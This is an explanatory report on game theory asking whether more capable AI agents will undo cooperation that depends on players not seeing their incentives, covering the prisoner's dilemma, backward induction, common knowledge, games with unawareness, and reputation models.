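# Will More Capable AI Agents Destroy Cooperation That Depends on Not Seeing the Incentives?

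## The question and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Cooperation is one of its oldest subjects. In this report, participants cooperate when they act so that together they do better than if each took the best action for itself alone. Neighbours who keep a shared well clean are cooperating, and so are two shops that both keep their prices high at their customers' expense.

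Cooperation can last either because the participants understand their incentives or because they don't. Suppose two companies share a computing cluster, and each has a software agent that books time on it and gives back the hours it doesn't need. This practice may last because if one agent hoarded hours, the other would soon do the same, or because neither agent has worked out that it could hoard without retaliation. More capable agents, which see every option and its consequences, would keep giving back hours where hoarding brings retaliation and would probably stop where it doesn't. Both theory and experiment are needed to find out how much cooperation depends on not seeing the incentives, and whether AI agents will destroy it.

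### A single encounter

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose independently whether to cooperate or to defect, where defection is the action that pays the individual more in the single encounter and leaves the group worse off. The name comes from a story about two prisoners: a prosecutor offers each of them leniency for confessing, and both confess, although both would have done better by keeping silent. The economist Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, puts these numbers on the game, with the row player's payoff first:

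| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns Row one more point either way, so it is *strictly dominant*, meaning that it does better whatever the others do. In this table, cooperating takes one point from the player who does it and gives the other player three. Two cooperators therefore each get two points more than two defectors would, yet either could gain another point by defecting.

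A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see why it should defect. In a single encounter, defection does better whatever the partner does, so no false belief about the partner can make cooperation the better choice. A player who cooperates anyway has not thought of defecting, is wrong about its own payoffs, or wants something that the payoff table leaves out. Beliefs about the partner start to matter when the game is repeated.

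### Ten rounds, and everyone knows it

If the same players meet exactly ten times, both defect in round ten, as they would in a single encounter, because nothing follows it. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot earn cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and every earlier round. Solving a game from its last move to its first is called *backward induction*. *Unravelling* is the process in which defection at one point removes the reason to cooperate at the point before it. Each player ends with 0, whereas ten rounds of cooperation would have given each of them 20.

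This argument does depend on beliefs about the partner. To defect in round nine, a player must expect the partner to defect in round ten whatever happens in round nine, which means believing that the partner is rational and knows that round ten is the last. To defect in round eight, the player must also believe that the partner believes the same about it. Each earlier round adds another level of belief. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late but each may think that nobody else does. Once one student mentions it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, even though everyone already knew that the instructor would be late.

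Cooperation can be very sensitive to those upper levels. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

The idea that people cooperate because they cannot reason all the way to the end is as old as the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, observed that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. A computer program can easily do so, but it would still need grounds for thinking that its partner had done the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma remarks that it may seem unfortunate to attribute our cooperation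 to "certain deficiencies of knowledge or ability" rather than to some extra capacity.

### No known last round

Nash's comments also contained the alternative, a game in which every round has some chance of being followed by another and no round is ever known to be the last. Backward induction cannot start without a known last round. The weight that a player puts on the next round relative to the present one is written δ. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) interprets δ as the probability that the interaction continues, but δ can also reflect impatience.

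Let both players follow a strategy called *grim trigger*: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects earns 3 at once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The numerator is what a defector gains today, and the denominator is the difference between the defector's payoff today and the payoff in each later round of punishment. At δ = 1/2, cooperation is worth 4 and defection 3. At δ = 1/4, cooperation is worth only about 2.67, and defection is still worth 3. The threat of permanent defection is believable because once both players expect it, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Cooperation can hold even when both players know all of this and know that the other knows it. It doesn't depend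 on anyone overlooking the incentive to defect, so a more capable player who checks the calculation will reach the same answer.

Constant defection from the first round is also an equilibrium at every value of δ, so these calculations don't establish that players will cooperate. A player who thinks the partner equally likely to follow grim trigger or to defect throughout does better with grim trigger only when δ is at least 1/2, because cooperating with a defector loses a point in the first round. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experimental data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. It found cooperation more likely where it can be an equilibrium, but common only where it is also robust to doubt about the partner. It also estimated first-round cooperation for payoffs that are equivalent, after rescaling, to those in the table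 above. Among players in their fifteenth repeated game, the estimate was about 20 per cent when the chance of another round was 0.105, only 50 per cent when it was 0.5, though that is well above the one-third threshold, and 81 per cent when it was 0.895.

### Four kinds of strategic blindness

*Strategic blindness* is any failure to see a feature of the game that would change a player's best action. It has at least four forms, and removing one may not remove another.

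Game theorists say a player who has not conceived of an option is *unaware* of it, and they distinguish unawareness from uncertainty. Someone who doubts that a bridge is safe can test it, which someone who has never heard of the bridge would not think to do. A player who knows only the option "cooperate" in the dilemma feels no temptation to defect. Two such players can keep cooperating indefinitely because their play never contradicts their view of the game. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) calls this property *self-confirming*.

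A player may also know every option but be wrong about what the other player knows. Feinberg constructs a game in which Alice and Bob both know all the available actions, but Alice believes that Bob has not heard of one of hers. If he had not, the two could settle on a pair of actions worth 3 to each. Alice expects Bob to play his part in that pair, so she uses the action she thinks is secret, expecting to get 4. Bob knows about the action and about her mistake, and he protects himself. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. If all the actions were common knowledge, the only equilibrium would give them 2 each. Misperception therefore does not always help cooperation, although a related mistake can keep two players cooperating through nine rounds of a ten-round dilemma.

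Misreading the payoffs has a different effect. Suppose a player thinks a lone defector gets 1 instead of 3. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) distinguishes two motives for defecting: greed, the wish to get more than mutual cooperation yields, and fear, the wish not to be left cooperating alone. The misreading removes greed, because defecting against a cooperator now seems to yield 1 when cooperating would yield 2. It leaves fear unchanged, because cooperating with a defector still yields −1 when defecting would yield 0. This player will therefore cooperate with a partner it trusts and defect against one it doesn't, and a correct payoff table would be enough to make it defect against the trusted partner too.

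Finally, a player may lack *counterfactual feedback*, meaning information about what an action not taken would have earned. An agent that learns only from its own results may know that it can defect and have no false beliefs about the rules. But if it has only cooperated and earned 2 each time, it has never seen the 3 that defecting would earn. A pricing program that never tries a lower price has the same problem. Some experimenting would fix this, but experimenting with known options may never reveal an option the player hasn't conceived of.

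In practice the four can overlap, and missing feedback is often why a misread payoff stays misread. The test for all four is whether cooperating would still be a best response after the player corrected the error. If a player has never thought of defecting, its cooperation fails the test in a single encounter. In an open-ended game at δ = 1/2, against a partner who follows grim trigger, the same player passes because cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. Its cooperation there doesn't depend on its blindness. A player who believes that δ is 1/2 when it is really 1/5 fails, because cooperating is worth only 2.5 to it, less than defecting.

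The effect of correcting the error depends on who corrects it. If one of two blind players in a single encounter discovers defection, it gets 3 and its partner gets −1. If both discover it, each gets 0, and both are worse off than before. One agent being more capable than the rest is therefore a different case from all of them being more capable. The test also doesn't predict behaviour by itself. Cooperation may never start even if it would pass the test, as the experimental figures show, and it may last despite failing the test as long as nothing exposes the error.

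### When understanding helps

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. They counted understanding other agents among the capabilities this requires. Part of that understanding is reasoning about what others believe about one's own beliefs, and so on. They wrote that such reasoning "can sometimes be critical for cooperation, at other times it may undermine it".

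They illustrate the harm with a repeated dilemma that has a known end. Players defect immediately if their knowledge of the game's length (each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on) has at least as many levels as there are rounds. With fewer levels, backward induction cannot fully unravel their cooperation. They also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly. Key results from that line of work later failed to replicate in pre-registered studies, so the case for harm rests mostly on the theoretical example.

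They model the benefit with what they call a one-sided assurance game, in which two researchers choose a problem to work on. Column prefers problem C whatever Row does, and would like Row to work on it too. Row is happy with either problem as long as the two work on it together.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row works on C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row works on D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

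Column does better with C whatever Row chooses. If Row knows this, Row chooses C too and each gets 1. If Row doesn't know it, Row has to guess what Column will do, and with these payoffs C is the better choice only if Row thinks the chance of Column choosing C is about 52 per cent or more. If Row thinks the chance is lower, Row picks D and gets 0, while Column picks C and gets 0.5. Row's ignorance is the only obstacle to cooperation here, and once both cooperate, the outcome passes the test because neither researcher would want to switch.

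In the assurance game the best joint outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, while in the single prisoner's dilemma it is not an equilibrium. Understanding a game tends to move players towards equilibrium, so whether it helps them depends on the game. Other games, such as the stag hunt, have both a good equilibrium and a bad one. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Dafoe and colleagues note that knowing the payoffs is not enough in such games, and that players also need a way to coordinate their expectations, for instance by talking.

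### Capability, aims and outsiders

*Capability* here means the ability to represent options, consequences and other agents' reasoning, whatever the agent wants. Dafoe and colleagues likewise take agents' preferences as given and leave it to alignment research to make a machine's preferences match what people intend. The separation is important because an agent can understand the dilemma perfectly and still cooperate. An agent that cooperates gives up one point and its partner gains three, so an agent that values a partner's point at more than a third of its own will cooperate even in a single encounter with a stranger. The payoffs in the table leave out the value this agent places on its partner's points, and once that is included, the agent faces no dilemma.

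Kind aims do not fully protect agents from the dilemma, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that it can arise between players with any goals, selfish or not, as long as the goals differ. Two AI agents that want nothing for themselves, each completely devoted to a different client, are as exposed to it as two egoists.

The loss of cooperation is not always regrettable, because some cooperation harms others. Dafoe and colleagues give the examples of bidders who collude in an auction and students who share answers in an exam. In a prisoner's dilemma between two shops, cooperating could mean charging a high price and defecting undercutting it. The customers do not appear in the payoff table, but they gain if the shops notice that undercutting is profitable.

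The same paper hypothesizes that large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare on the whole. Its reasons are that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, that gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, and that larger cooperative structures have historically done better than small parasitic ones. The paper says that this argument depends on the social context. The hypothesis also applies only to broadly distributed increases, which excludes cases where sellers have software that learns to keep prices up and buyers have nothing comparable.

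## How false beliefs about the other player sustain cooperation

A player who has worked out that both sides should defect in all ten rounds still has to consider whether its partner has too. If the partner will cooperate as long as the player does, defecting in round one earns 3 points once but gives up 2 points in every later round. Two players who both understand the game can therefore still cooperate through most of it, because each wrongly believes the other doesn't understand it or is unsure whether the other does.

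### Games within a game

Theorists usually assume that all the players have the same game in mind. Feinberg drops this assumption. He defines a *game with unawareness* as a collection of ordinary games, one for each point of view. The collection includes the real game, the game as Alice sees it, the game as Bob sees it, the game Alice thinks Bob sees, the game Alice thinks Bob thinks she sees, and so on. Any game except the real one may lack some of the real players or actions.

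Four conditions tie the games together:

- Alice considers Bob's point of view exactly when Bob is a player in the game she sees.
- Any player or action that she thinks Bob has in mind must also be in her own picture, since she could not otherwise attribute it to him.
- If she thinks that Bob sees the game in a certain way, she also thinks that he takes himself to see it in that way.
- A smaller picture may leave things out, but it may not contain payoffs that are absent from the larger one.

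None of this requires players to have correct beliefs about each other. Alice can know of an action and wrongly believe that Bob doesn't, but she cannot believe that Bob knows of an action she has never thought of.

Alice predicts what Bob would do in the game she thinks he sees, then chooses her best response in the game she sees herself. In a repeated game, the players' views of the game can change between rounds, because a move may reveal something a player had not considered or show that its partner knows more than the player thought.

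### Nine rounds of cooperation between two defectors

Feinberg applies this to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 3 and −1 when only one player defects. Alice and Bob both know they can defect, but each thinks the other has never thought of defecting and sees a game in which cooperation is the only action. While both cooperate, neither sees anything that would change this belief. As soon as either defects, the full game becomes common knowledge.

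Suppose Alice plans to defect for the first time in round *k*. She earns 2 in each of the *k* − 1 rounds before that and 3 in round *k*. After that she earns nothing, because Bob now knows everything she knows and backward induction leads both of them to defect for the rest of the game. Her total is

2(*k* − 1) + 3 = 2*k* + 1.

She would therefore get 3 points by defecting in round one, 19 by defecting in round nine, 21 by defecting in round ten, and 20 by never defecting. So she plans to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, expecting 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 points. Bob makes the same plan. Both are surprised when the other defects in round ten, and each ends with 18 points. If all of this had been common knowledge from the start, each would have ended with 0.

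Both players in this example have found the profitable defection and intend to use it. They wait because defecting early would reveal this to the partner, and keeping the partner from learning it is worth 2 points a round. For the same reason, neither has any motive to correct the other's false belief.

Feinberg then adds one level of misperception. Each player now knows that the other knows about defection, but thinks the other believes them to be ignorant of it. Alice therefore expects Bob to cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, as he did in the original example. Defecting in round nine would earn her 8 × 2 + 3 = 19, compared with 18 if she waited until round ten, when Bob would defect too. Bob reasons in the same way, so cooperation stops after round eight and each gets 16.

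The same steps can be taken further than Feinberg takes them. Call it one level of correct belief when both players know that defection is possible, two levels when each also knows that the other knows, and so on. Every extra level brings the first defection forward by a round:

| Levels of correct belief on both sides | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Points for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
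| 1 | 9 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, better understanding destroys cooperation gradually, and it takes ten levels to destroy it all. Two agents that both discover defection lose one of ten rounds of cooperation as long as each underestimates the other.

The outcome also depends on who improves. Suppose both players start at one level and get 18 each. If Alice alone moves up to two levels, she defects in round nine and gets 19, while Bob gets 15. If Bob moves up as well, both get 16. Either player gains by being the only one to reason a level deeper, but both are worse off when both do it, so the choice of how deeply to reason is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

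### When a mistake about awareness ruins both players

The false beliefs in the ten-round game are good for both players, but false beliefs of the same type can also destroy value. In the case described earlier, where Alice thinks that one of her actions is secret, Feinberg uses these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
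| **Alice plays a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

The "secret" action is a3, so Alice thinks Bob sees only the top two rows. In that smaller game, a1 and b2 form an equilibrium, so she expects Bob to play b2 and responds with a3. Bob foresees this and plays b3, his best reply to a3. They end with payoffs of 0 and 1, although each would get at least 2 in every equilibrium of either the full game or the smaller one.

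Bob understands both the game and Alice's error, and he makes no mistakes himself, but he gets only 1, half of what he would have got in the full game's only equilibrium, a2 and b1. Understanding her error lets him avoid getting 0, but he can't get 2 because that depends on what Alice expects him to do.

In the ten-round dilemma, Alice's false belief gave her a reason to wait, because defecting would have ended a profitable run of cooperation. In this game the players move only once, so believing that Bob is unprepared gives her a reason to strike immediately.

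A better-informed player may also keep its partner ignorant even when sharing the information would raise their joint payoff. In another of Feinberg's examples, Alice is a baker who is due to deliver to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Bob notices unexpected roadworks, which give the delivery an even chance of failing. If he says nothing, Alice sets out as planned and each of them can expect 0 on average. If he calls her, she can use the contract's unforeseen-events clause to bake on Tuesday instead and still collect the full price. She then makes 3 and Bob loses 2, so Bob doesn't call, even though calling would raise their joint total from 0 to 1. Feinberg then introduces Carol, an employee of Alice's who lives near the roadworks and gains by texting Alice about them. Bob has never thought of Carol, so he expects 0 from staying silent but gets −2.

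### A small doubt can be enough

In the ten-round example, Alice is certain that Bob has not thought of defecting. That is a strong belief to attribute to a capable agent, but cooperation can survive with a much weaker one. Feinberg (2004), in *Subjective Reasoning*, had already shown that "a small grain of uncertainty about unawareness" can lead rational players to cooperate in a finitely repeated dilemma. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had earlier applied the same general idea to players who are aware of every option and unsure only how their partner will behave.

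A simple calculation shows why a small doubt can have a large effect. Suppose a player meets a rival who is a conditional cooperator playing grim trigger with probability *p*, and who defects in every round with probability 1 − *p*. The game lasts *T* rounds, and the player compares two plans.

If it cooperates until the last round, or until the rival defects, it gets 2 in each of *T* − 1 rounds and 3 in the last from the conditional cooperator, which makes 2*T* + 1. From the constant defector it gets −1 in the first round and 0 after that. If it defects throughout, it gets 3 once from the conditional cooperator and nothing from the constant defector. Cooperating is the better plan when

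*p*(2*T* + 1) − (1 − *p*) > 3*p*, that is, when *p* > 1/(2*T* − 1).

The threshold is 1/19, or a little over 5 per cent, for ten rounds and 1/199, or about half of one per cent, for a hundred. For a single round it is 1, so uncertainty about the rival cannot make cooperation worthwhile, as in the single encounter discussed earlier. If one rival in ten is a conditional cooperator, a player who starts by cooperating earns an average of 1.2 points over ten rounds, while one who defects throughout earns 0.3. No other plan does better against this rival, because the player learns the rival's type from its first move, and defecting in round one ends any chance of cooperation.

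The player in this calculation doesn't have to believe anything false. It may know exactly how common conditional cooperators are and be unsure only whether this rival is one. More intelligence would not change its answer, but better information about the rival might.

The comparison is much simpler than the equilibrium that Kreps and colleagues study, because its constant defector never considers what its own moves reveal, whereas a rational rival would. In their model, Column thinks there is a small probability, *q*, that Row can only play *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Otherwise, Row is rational and has the ordinary payoffs.

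If it ever becomes common knowledge that Row is rational, backward induction applies and both players get 0 from then on. A tit-for-tat player never defects against a partner who has just cooperated, so if Row does this, it reveals that it is rational. Row then gets at most 3 in that round and 0 in every later round.

If Row imitates tit-for-tat instead, Column continues to think that Row may really be a tit-for-tat player, which in a long game is reason enough for Column to cooperate. Row benefits almost as much as Column does, because with these payoffs a player using tit-for-tat can never fall more than 4 points behind its partner. So while enough rounds remain, a rational Row imitates tit-for-tat with certainty. Column will defect only in a limited number of rounds, because each defection provokes another and loses Column more points than it gains.

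Kreps and colleagues prove that there is a limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on *q* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so defection takes up a smaller share of the game as the game gets longer. The limit holds in every equilibrium of the type they study, which is a stronger result than showing that cooperation is possible.

Their bounds are loose, however. With the payoffs used here and *q* at 10 per cent, the proof guarantees Row's imitation of tit-for-tat only while more than 52 rounds remain. In a case the paper gives, Row is certain to be a tit-for-tat player and Column should defect only at the very end, yet the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds. The theorem guarantees nothing for a ten-round game with a small doubt. The 1/19 above applies only to the simplified rival.

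The doubt can also be about what the other player knows rather than how it will behave. Kreps and colleagues show that their results still hold if Row is rational and Column knows it, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat until near the end in the hope of deceiving Column. Column is not deceived but acts as if it were, because it profits from the cooperation too. Both players also keep up the pretence if Row knows that Column knows, but Column isn't sure of this. Kreps and colleagues note that the argument can be extended to further levels of doubt indefinitely.

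In this model's layered cases, a capable agent that sees through its partner's imitation still plays along, because exposing it would reduce both players' payoffs to 0. Cooperation lasts even when both players know every fact about the game and about each other's rationality, as long as those facts are not common knowledge.

Some doubts about the other player can sustain cooperation only if both players have them. In a second model, a player might enjoy mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to taking advantage of a cooperative partner. If only one player might have such tastes and everyone knows that the other has the ordinary payoffs, both defect throughout. The ordinary player is sure to defect in the last round. Its partner foresees this and defects as well, because even a player with such tastes doesn't enjoy cooperating with a defector. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier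 round in turn. If each player thinks that the other might have such tastes, cooperation can last until the final few rounds. But there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation, so each player has to expect cooperation before it will cooperate.

### An end date that is almost common knowledge

A player must know which round is last to reason back from it. Neyman proved that cooperation is possible even when the end date is very nearly common knowledge. In his setting, players always know the number of rounds to within some fixed margin, and with probability 1 − ε they know it exactly. In that case, both also know that both know it, and so on, for a number of levels equal to ε times the number of rounds. The actual length differs from its average by only an exponentially small amount. An earlier discussion paper, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, reached a similar result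 with a margin of just one round.

In a thousand-round game with ε at 0.01, for example, players would nearly always know the exact length and would have ten levels of knowledge about it, far fewer than the thousand that backward induction needs. Neyman's theorem shows that departures of this size from common knowledge of the length can support almost any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure on its own, including near-constant cooperation. The theorem does not predict which of these outcomes players will reach.

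Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, illustrates the mechanism with two partners on a joint project. A partner who works loses one point and gives the other partner three, which produces the same payoffs used here. Each partner privately knows when it will leave, and the project ends when either one leaves. So each knows a date by which the game must end, but not the other's date.

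A partner who will leave after tomorrow will shirk tomorrow, since she has nothing to lose by then. If her leaving date and her colleague's are unrelated, he will probably stay longer than she will, so he expects cooperation tomorrow and will work then unless she shirks today. Working today therefore lets her shirk tomorrow while he works, and collect 3. The same reasoning keeps her working in every earlier period. Cooperation until one partner's last day is an equilibrium whenever the chance that both stay for another period is at least one third. This is the threshold found earlier for a game with no known last round, although here each partner knows a date by which the game will end.

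Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if the partners may be leaving on the same date, for example because their employer is going bankrupt. With these payoffs, the simple strategy of working until somebody shirks stops being an equilibrium once the chance of a shared leaving date reaches one half. Salmi constructs another equilibrium, in which partners start to randomise between working and shirking as their own leaving date approaches. Each day that a partner keeps working is then evidence that their date is not close. For practically any chance of a shared date below 100%, average payoffs approach those of full cooperation as the expected length of the project grows. Salmi suggests that organisations facing a restructuring may therefore do better to tell employees privately rather than publicly.

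In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), experimenters created the same gap by giving two players different signals of the game's length. One signal was correct and the other was five rounds too low, which makes cooperation until the second-to-last round an equilibrium outcome.

### Short-sightedness that others can see

A player gains by defecting one round before its partner, so players might look further and further ahead until no cooperation is left. *Three Steps Ahead* (Heller, 2014) examines whether this has to happen. In its model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a repeated dilemma of random length. A player with foresight *k* learns when the game will end once *k* rounds remain, so until then it can't reason backward from the last round. Levels of foresight that earn more become more common. Each player also has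 some chance of seeing its partner's level of foresight before play begins.

Heller finds a stable population in which some players look one step ahead and the rest look three. All of them cooperate while the end is too far off for them to foresee. One-step players defect only in the last round, while three-step players defect in the last two, or in the last three if they recognise the partner as another three-step player.

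A one-step player loses a point in the second-last round by cooperating with a three-step partner who has begun to defect. But a three-step partner who recognises its short-sightedness cooperates with it for an extra round. Such a player cannot defect early, so its short-sightedness works like a promise not to, and the partner has no need to pre-empt it. Each type does better when it is rarer, which keeps both in the population.

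Suppose each player gets 5 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 0, and foresight takes almost nothing off a player's score. The mixture is then stable if the chance of seeing a partner's foresight is between about 31 and 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, half the population looks one step ahead and half looks three. With the payoffs of the ten-round example, Heller's proof applies only if looking three steps ahead takes between a ninth and a third of a point off a player's score, so it does not apply when foresight carries no penalty.

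The upper limit matters most. Below the lower limit, partners notice short-sightedness too seldom for it to be an advantage. Above the upper limit, players who recognise each other's foresight enter what Heller calls an "arms race" towards earlier defection, and no stable population remains in which everyone cooperates at the start. AI agents would be close to the upper limit if they could inspect one another's abilities far more reliably than people can, for instance by telling which model the other runs on. In this model, foresight endangers cooperation when it both takes little effort and is visible to others. Low effort alone is compatible with a population in which most players look one or three steps ahead.

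Populations that defect from the first round can also be stable, but Heller argues that they are fragile when games are long. With the payoffs just given and a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one, conditional cooperators would outperform the defectors even if they made up only about one in 400 of the population.

### What unravelling requires

Cooperation in a finite game can unravel completely even without full common knowledge. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that a number of levels of knowledge proportional to the length of the game is enough, which agrees with the ten levels for ten rounds in the table above. But players must be nearly certain at each level, because in a long game even very small doubts of the kind that Kreps and colleagues, Neyman, and Salmi describe can leave room for cooperation.

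Players must also know how the other player will act. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, analyzes a game in which Ann and Bob take turns either to stop or to continue. If Ann stops at the first move, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob stops at the second, she gets 1 and he gets 4, and if Ann stops at the third, she gets 4 and he gets 3. Their combined payoff keeps rising, but each player prefers stopping now to having the other stop at the next move. Aumann proves that Ann stops at the first move if, at the outset, it is common knowledge that both players will choose rationally at every move they actually reach.

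The proof starts from the latest move that play could reach under this assumption. Suppose it is the third. At the second move, Bob knows that the game will go no further than the third, so he can expect 3 from continuing and 4 from stopping. A rational Bob stops, so play cannot reach the third move. The same argument rules out every move except the first.

Researchers have disagreed about what rational players would do after a surprising move. If Ann continues, she has done something that common knowledge of rationality rules out, and it is not obvious why Bob should still expect her to be rational. Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily return to backward induction after such a surprise. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that players always follow the backward induction path if it is common knowledge that they would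 be rational at every move, including moves that are never reached. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved the opposite conclusion. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the disagreement to two readings of the phrase "if the player were to reach this move" and shows that each result is correct on its own reading. Aumann's centipede proof avoids the problem because it refers only to moves that players reach.

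Balkenborg and Winter show in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* that each player needs to know only that the players will be rational at later moves. What happened at earlier moves is irrelevant. These theorems are about games in which players take turns, whereas players in the repeated dilemma move at the same time. The condition still fits the ten-round dilemma, because a player deciding whether to defect in round one needs to know how its partner will reason in the next nine rounds.

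An agent that can work out the payoffs and the backward-induction argument by itself still cannot work out whether its partner has done the same, when its partner thinks the game will end, or what its partner believes about it. Knowing that the partner is highly capable doesn't settle these questions, because a developer may have built a highly capable agent to reciprocate. An agent that cannot see those instructions has the same doubt that Kreps and colleagues describe about whether its partner is playing tit-for-tat.

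Cooperation of this type is therefore less vulnerable to each agent getting better at reasoning privately than to anything that makes the agents' reasoning, aims and end date public among them. For example, cooperation can survive each agent discovering alone that every agent maximises its own profit and that their dealings will stop after round ten, but it could end if a platform announced the same facts to all its agents.

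## Which misperceptions survive play, and which are worth keeping

A false belief can sustain cooperation only until the players see something that contradicts it. In the ten-round dilemma, Alice and Bob each believed until the tenth round that the other had never thought of defecting. Other false beliefs can last indefinitely because nothing the players do exposes them. Players also earn more with some false beliefs than they would with the truth, so they might do better not to correct them even if they could.

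### Learning and discovery

Economists often explain an equilibrium as the point at which learning stops. People play the same game many times, learn how the others behave, and end up with beliefs that further play doesn't contradict. Burkhard Schipper argues in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* that this explanation can fail when players are unaware of some options. A player who discovers something adds a possibility she had never conceived of, whereas learning rules out possibilities she had already considered. After a discovery, she is in effect playing a different game the next time she plays.

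In his first example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her whichever he chooses, so she delegates. But the agent has a third option that she has never imagined, and it is better for him than the other two. He takes it and gets 10, while she gets 0. Now that she knows about this option, she can work out that he would choose it again, so next time she does the job herself, and neither player has anything left to discover.

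Both players acted rationally in the first game, but their play revealed something that changed the principal's picture of it. Schipper calls such a picture "self-destroying". The principal's second picture is self-confirming, because acting on it reveals nothing that would change it.

In Schipper's second example, the principal still doesn't know at first about the agent's tempting option, and the agent doesn't know about one of her moves. If he chose one of his ordinary options, she could follow it with that move and give both of them their best result. Unaware of this, he prefers the tempting option and takes it. She then discovers his option, but he never discovers her move, because he would first have to make a choice that looks worse to him. In another of Schipper's examples, both players permanently overlook some of each other's actions.

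The agent's lasting ignorance hurts both players. The principal would gain by telling him about her move, but the rules of this game don't let her. If the agent had once chosen the ordinary option by mistake, the principal would have made her move, and he would have seen that this path was better. They would have kept to it from then on, and the principal would never have found out about the tempting option, because the agent would no longer have had a reason to use it. Her ignorance would have been harmless, since learning about an option he doesn't want would not change what she does.

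Players who can't talk can sometimes reveal an option by using it. Schipper describes two players who meet twice and want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The first player also has an outside option worth 2, which the second player has never heard of. The first player takes it at the first meeting so that the second player will discover it, then turns it down at the next. The second player can now infer that the first player is aiming for more than 2, and makes the choice the first player prefers.

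### Where discovery stops

Schipper proves that for every finite game with unawareness, some process of discovery by rational players ends in a self-confirming game, and that this game has an equilibrium that play doesn't contradict. Discovery must end because there are only finitely many combinations of things the players can be aware of, and players in this model never forget, so they can't return to an earlier state of awareness once they have left it. Discovery may still stop long before every player is aware of everything.

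The result depends on several assumptions. The same players meet each time, and they credit one another with as much rationality as the moves they have seen allow. When they discover an action, they also understand what payoff it would give them. Schipper notes that the last assumption isn't always realistic, since Röntgen did not immediately realise that X-rays were harmful when he discovered them.

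The assumption that matters most for cooperation is that the players are impatient. They do what is best in the current game and ignore how it might affect later ones, so they never accept a loss now to learn something useful. In one example, a player can end the game at once, which gives both players 4, or continue along a path that seems to guarantee 3. An impatient player takes the 4. But continuing leads to an option the player has never thought of that is better for both. A player who suspected that the game contained more than they could see, and who expected to play it again, might give up one point to find out.

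### The ten-round game, played again

Schipper's model doesn't strictly cover Feinberg's ten-round game, because Alice is deluded about what Bob knows, and players in the model can overlook things but can't hold delusions. We can still ask his question of whether rational play leaves the players' view of the game intact.

Two players who each wrongly believe that the other doesn't know about defection lose that belief when both defect in round ten. If they start a second ten-round game, both defect from round one. Each player gets 18 points in the first game and none in later games. Two players who had never thought of defecting would each get 20 points in every game.

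Planning ahead changes this result. Suppose Alice and Bob know at the start that they will play five ten-round games. If they treat each game separately, as Schipper's players do, each ends with 18 points in total. If they plan across all five, they are in effect playing one 50-round game. Each then has a reason to hide its knowledge of defection until round 50, which prolongs the false beliefs, and each ends with 49 × 2 = 98 points.

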